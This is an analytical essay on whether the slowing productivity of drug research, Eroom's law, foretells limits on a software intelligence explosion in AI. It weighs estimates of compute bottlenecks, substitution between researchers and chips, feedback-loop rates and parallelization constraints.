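In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can determine exactly whether each step of a proof is valid. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with its size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Lean verified the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

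With a test this good, making more attempts directly raises the chance of success. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a correct proof, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and the checker will identify it. If the checker wrongly passed 1% of the bad proofs, it would pass about 10,000 of them along with any correct one. Drug companies are closer to this second situation, and they have to use human trials to separate the good candidates from the bad.

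AI research includes some work that resembles mathematics and some that resembles drug development.

| Work | Quick test | Main weakness of the quick test | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker | Can't judge whether a theorem matters | The same check |
| Making AI software run faster | Timing it | Shows nothing about new abilities | The same measurement |
| New AI architectures and training methods | Small training run | May not predict results at full scale | Full-scale training run, over weeks or months |
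| Drug research | Cells and animals | Often respond differently from patients | Human trials, over years |

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as running existing models more efficiently, and less with new architectures. Some of the easy work also has limited room for improvement. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can at most double in speed. AI could therefore produce a "growth spurt" that ends once only the problems it can't help with remain.

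### Small training runs and animal models

AI companies can't afford to try every idea at full scale, so they test many of them on small models first. These small training runs are the closest equivalent in AI research to animal tests of drugs, because they are quick and cheap but may not predict how an idea will work at full scale.

Some evidence suggests that small training runs do mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given level by about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over five years, those rates would compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. A company that judged ideas only by small runs could therefore reject methods that work very well at large scale. Animal models have more often had the opposite problem of making bad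 drugs look good.

If better algorithms need ever larger training runs to be useful, automated researchers could discover many of them and still lack the compute to benefit. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the gap. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones, which left little reason to look for methods that suit small models. If hardware stopped growing, researchers might look harder for those.

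Small training runs also have advantages over tests in mice. Researchers can train a series of models of increasing size and see whether an improvement grows or fades. Drug researchers can move from mice to monkeys, but they can't extrapolate a smooth trend across species to people. An AI company also finds out within months how a full-scale run went, so it can learn which small tests to trust. Drug companies can rarely measure the predictive validity of their tests this way.

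It still isn't easy, because companies make few full-scale runs and each one usually combines many changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to final training runs.

A test can also predict full-scale results accurately and still measure the wrong thing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve AI software from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. Progress on AI research benchmarks could accelerate while models got little better at tasks such as running a clinical trial. Scannell sees a similar problem in AI systems that learn to predict the results of an irrelevant cell assay.

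### The dispute over computing power

Even if small runs predict well, AI researchers need chips to run them. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* presents this need as the main obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. The essay estimates that if research effort were the only input, an explosion would be about as likely as not. But research also needs data from experiments. If research effort and compute are complements, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually achieve little until the company gets more chips.

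Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it looked at estimates from the rest of the economy. One study put σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. In the formula for complementary inputs, with equal weights, this would limit the speed-up to about five times, however many AI researchers there were. Epoch adds that software libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated much of the work in research, with only marginal gains. This is much like the argument from Eroom's law, though Epoch doesn't name the law.

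Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the essay, and Tamay Besiroglu made the case from the history of AI in Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*. Both had worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Patel is an investor in Mechanize. Besiroglu pointed out that software in general has improved by about 30% a year, roughly as fast as hardware, and that progress in AI algorithms sped up when companies began using much more compute. The main advances have also come from laboratories with plenty of chips. Many of these advances, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, made better use of chips.

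Patel replied that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers guessed they would still make about a third as much progress with a thirtieth of their compute. Erdil answered that a badly run company can waste its chips, so the first example shows only that good research matters too. As for the survey, a single researcher with few chips still benefits from what others discover with many, and nobody has seen what would happen if the whole industry had a thirtieth of its compute.

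Tom Davidson gives a longer reply in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that manufacturing is a poor guide because studies of it typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Over long periods, businesses also reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful, which pushes σ towards 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks.

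Davidson also argues that experiments will need less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that these runs grow as companies build bigger models. Davidson replies that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments of that size the world could run fell over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving at the same pace. This is probably his best evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because AI companies were also hiring quickly and the extra researchers may have made up for the drop in experiments.

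Davidson's other main argument is that economic estimates of σ imply implausibly low limits on how much AI software progress could speed up. By those estimates, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed it up by only 2 to 100 times. He thinks a limit below 10 is implausible, because such researchers could design much better experiments, abandon failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. The drug record is a reason to be wary of this argument, because chemists in 1990 could have made an equally convincing list of ways faster synthesis and screening would help.

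Davidson concludes that limited compute probably won't slow an intelligence explosion much in its early stages but may well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone will one day produce, in less than a year, gains equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how the ratio of compute to employees changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

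In their baseline version, σ is 2.58, so researchers can easily replace compute. Their alternative version counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of a leading training run, instead of raw compute. There σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

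The answers differ because prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages in the two versions. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Raw compute was getting much cheaper relative to wages, and companies that spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace something else. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and since companies still spent a larger share on these experiments, they presumably can't do without them.

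Neither version is clearly right, and the data are rough. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they admit this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute implies a very different ratio for the same year, though it may define research more broadly.

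The baseline result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling is a little over 300 times.

Even a σ of exactly 1, which implies no ceiling, would weaken the feedback loop. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the benefit of extra AI researchers would then depend on labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With that share, progress would accelerate only if doubling all research inputs eventually made algorithms more than eight times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that doubling the inputs doubles efficiency. However, this calculation covers only the number of AI researchers, who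 would also be getting smarter.

### Measuring the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid estimating σ by asking how much each improvement in AI speeds up AI research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without growth in outside inputs if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

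Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9% for each point that models gained. In February 2025, AI gave programmers little measurable help. Models gained 16 points between then and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated, so the true figure may be lower.

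An average over 16 points could also hide a faster recent gain. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the recent gain would be about 15% a point, which is at the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, although no system can yet design and develop its successor without people. In their 2026 summary for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists write that they don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

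People would also be a bottleneck until AI can do every research task, as in Jones's model of a laboratory. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar formula, by which automating 90% of the tasks in AI research would raise capacity to at most 100 times its original level if σ is 0.5, even with unlimited compute. This limit would disappear if AI did every task, but drug trials would still need patients.

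Trammell (2026) describes another limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra researchers help only if they can divide up the work, because two teams that make the same discovery are no more useful than one. Some steps must also wait for others. A company with more chips can do more training runs at once, but it can't make each run finish sooner without faster chips or other new technology. Standard growth models leave out these constraints, and so imply that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in ten minutes.

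Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when AI replaces human researchers, because copies of a model can share code and results without years of training. After that, progress would depend on how fast the tools for coordinating AI researchers improve. If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion might come later, or AI research might settle at a faster but steady pace.

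Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep costs down. Failing that, they suggest companies at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.

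Besiroglu told Patel that some companies already give different teams different resources but don't publish the results. He doubts that even those results would settle the question, because an intelligence explosion would involve a far more lopsided mix of thinking and compute than any company would normally choose. Still, such experiments would take weeks or months, while drug researchers would need years of human trials for a comparable test of their methods.

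### Explosive growth without an intelligence explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that AI software will improve explosively on its own, but they expect AI to transform the economy, with growth above 30% a year. Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. He expects smarter AI to be one of many changes that together raise growth.

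On this view, research matters less than most AI companies think. Epoch AI's essay estimates that R&D accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while investment in machines and other capital accounts for about half. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on labour for R&D. AI that did ordinary work would therefore add more to output than AI that did only research, and companies could reinvest that output in more machines.

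The essay also argues that research is unusually hard to automate. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, it classifies only six as pure abstract reasoning. The others include preparing tissue samples and directing studies of patients. By the time AI could do all of this, it could probably do most other jobs too.

Eroom's law doesn't impede this kind of growth, because an economy can expand enormously by building more of what people already know how to build. But such growth wouldn't necessarily cure Alzheimer's disease. It would help mainly by making laboratories, drug manufacturing and perhaps some trial work much cheaper.

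Erdil and Besiroglu's timeline has held up less well than their argument about complementary inputs. Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker can do by around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it a little sooner. When Erdil made that guess, AI agents, by his account, couldn't book a flight properly. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in a test by Anthropic. Besiroglu told Patel that if human-level AI arrived as early as 2027, he would think a software explosion quite likely, because companies could only have got there so soon through rapid progress in software.

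### How far Eroom's law bears on takeoff

The best argument for applying Eroom's law to takeoff is that AI research, like drug discovery, relies on quick tests in place of expensive ones, and AI speeds up the quick parts most. The clearest gains so far are in throughput. Cunningham and colleagues report that the code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Nobody knows whether algorithms improved correspondingly faster, because there are few reliable figures on the compute used to train recent models. If progress depends on full-scale training runs, more code and more small experiments could do as little for AI as more screening did for drugs.

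The best case against applying the drug record to AI is that AI research lacks some of the causes of Eroom's law. New drugs have to compete with cheap old ones, whereas AI researchers can build new algorithms on top of old ones. Companies can also train a model without years of human trials. Most importantly, better AI systems are more capable researchers and make experiments cheaper, so their gains feed back into research in a way that new drugs never did.

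Progress can be fast even while research productivity falls. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, productivity in AI research has therefore halved about every eight months, far faster than under Eroom's law. AI still improved rapidly because research effort grew as fast as productivity fell. In a software intelligence explosion, AI itself would supply that growth in effort.

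This second case is stronger for AI software, though it depends on small experiments remaining informative and on compute not becoming a tight limit. It is much weaker for takeoff in the broader sense that includes AI's effects on the world, because AI systems could become far better at AI research while new drugs still had to be tested in people.

AI software could therefore advance quickly while medicine and other physical technologies lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in abilities that are easy to check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to appear first in software and mathematics, perhaps with breakthroughs in computational chemistry, while messier fields move slowly. The mathematical results of late 2026 fit this pattern.

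The gap might close later if AI developed better tests or industrial growth made trials much cheaper, but the first results would still take time. If AI became far better than people at designing drugs in 2028, and trials took as long as they do now, a drug it designed that year would reach patients in about 2036.
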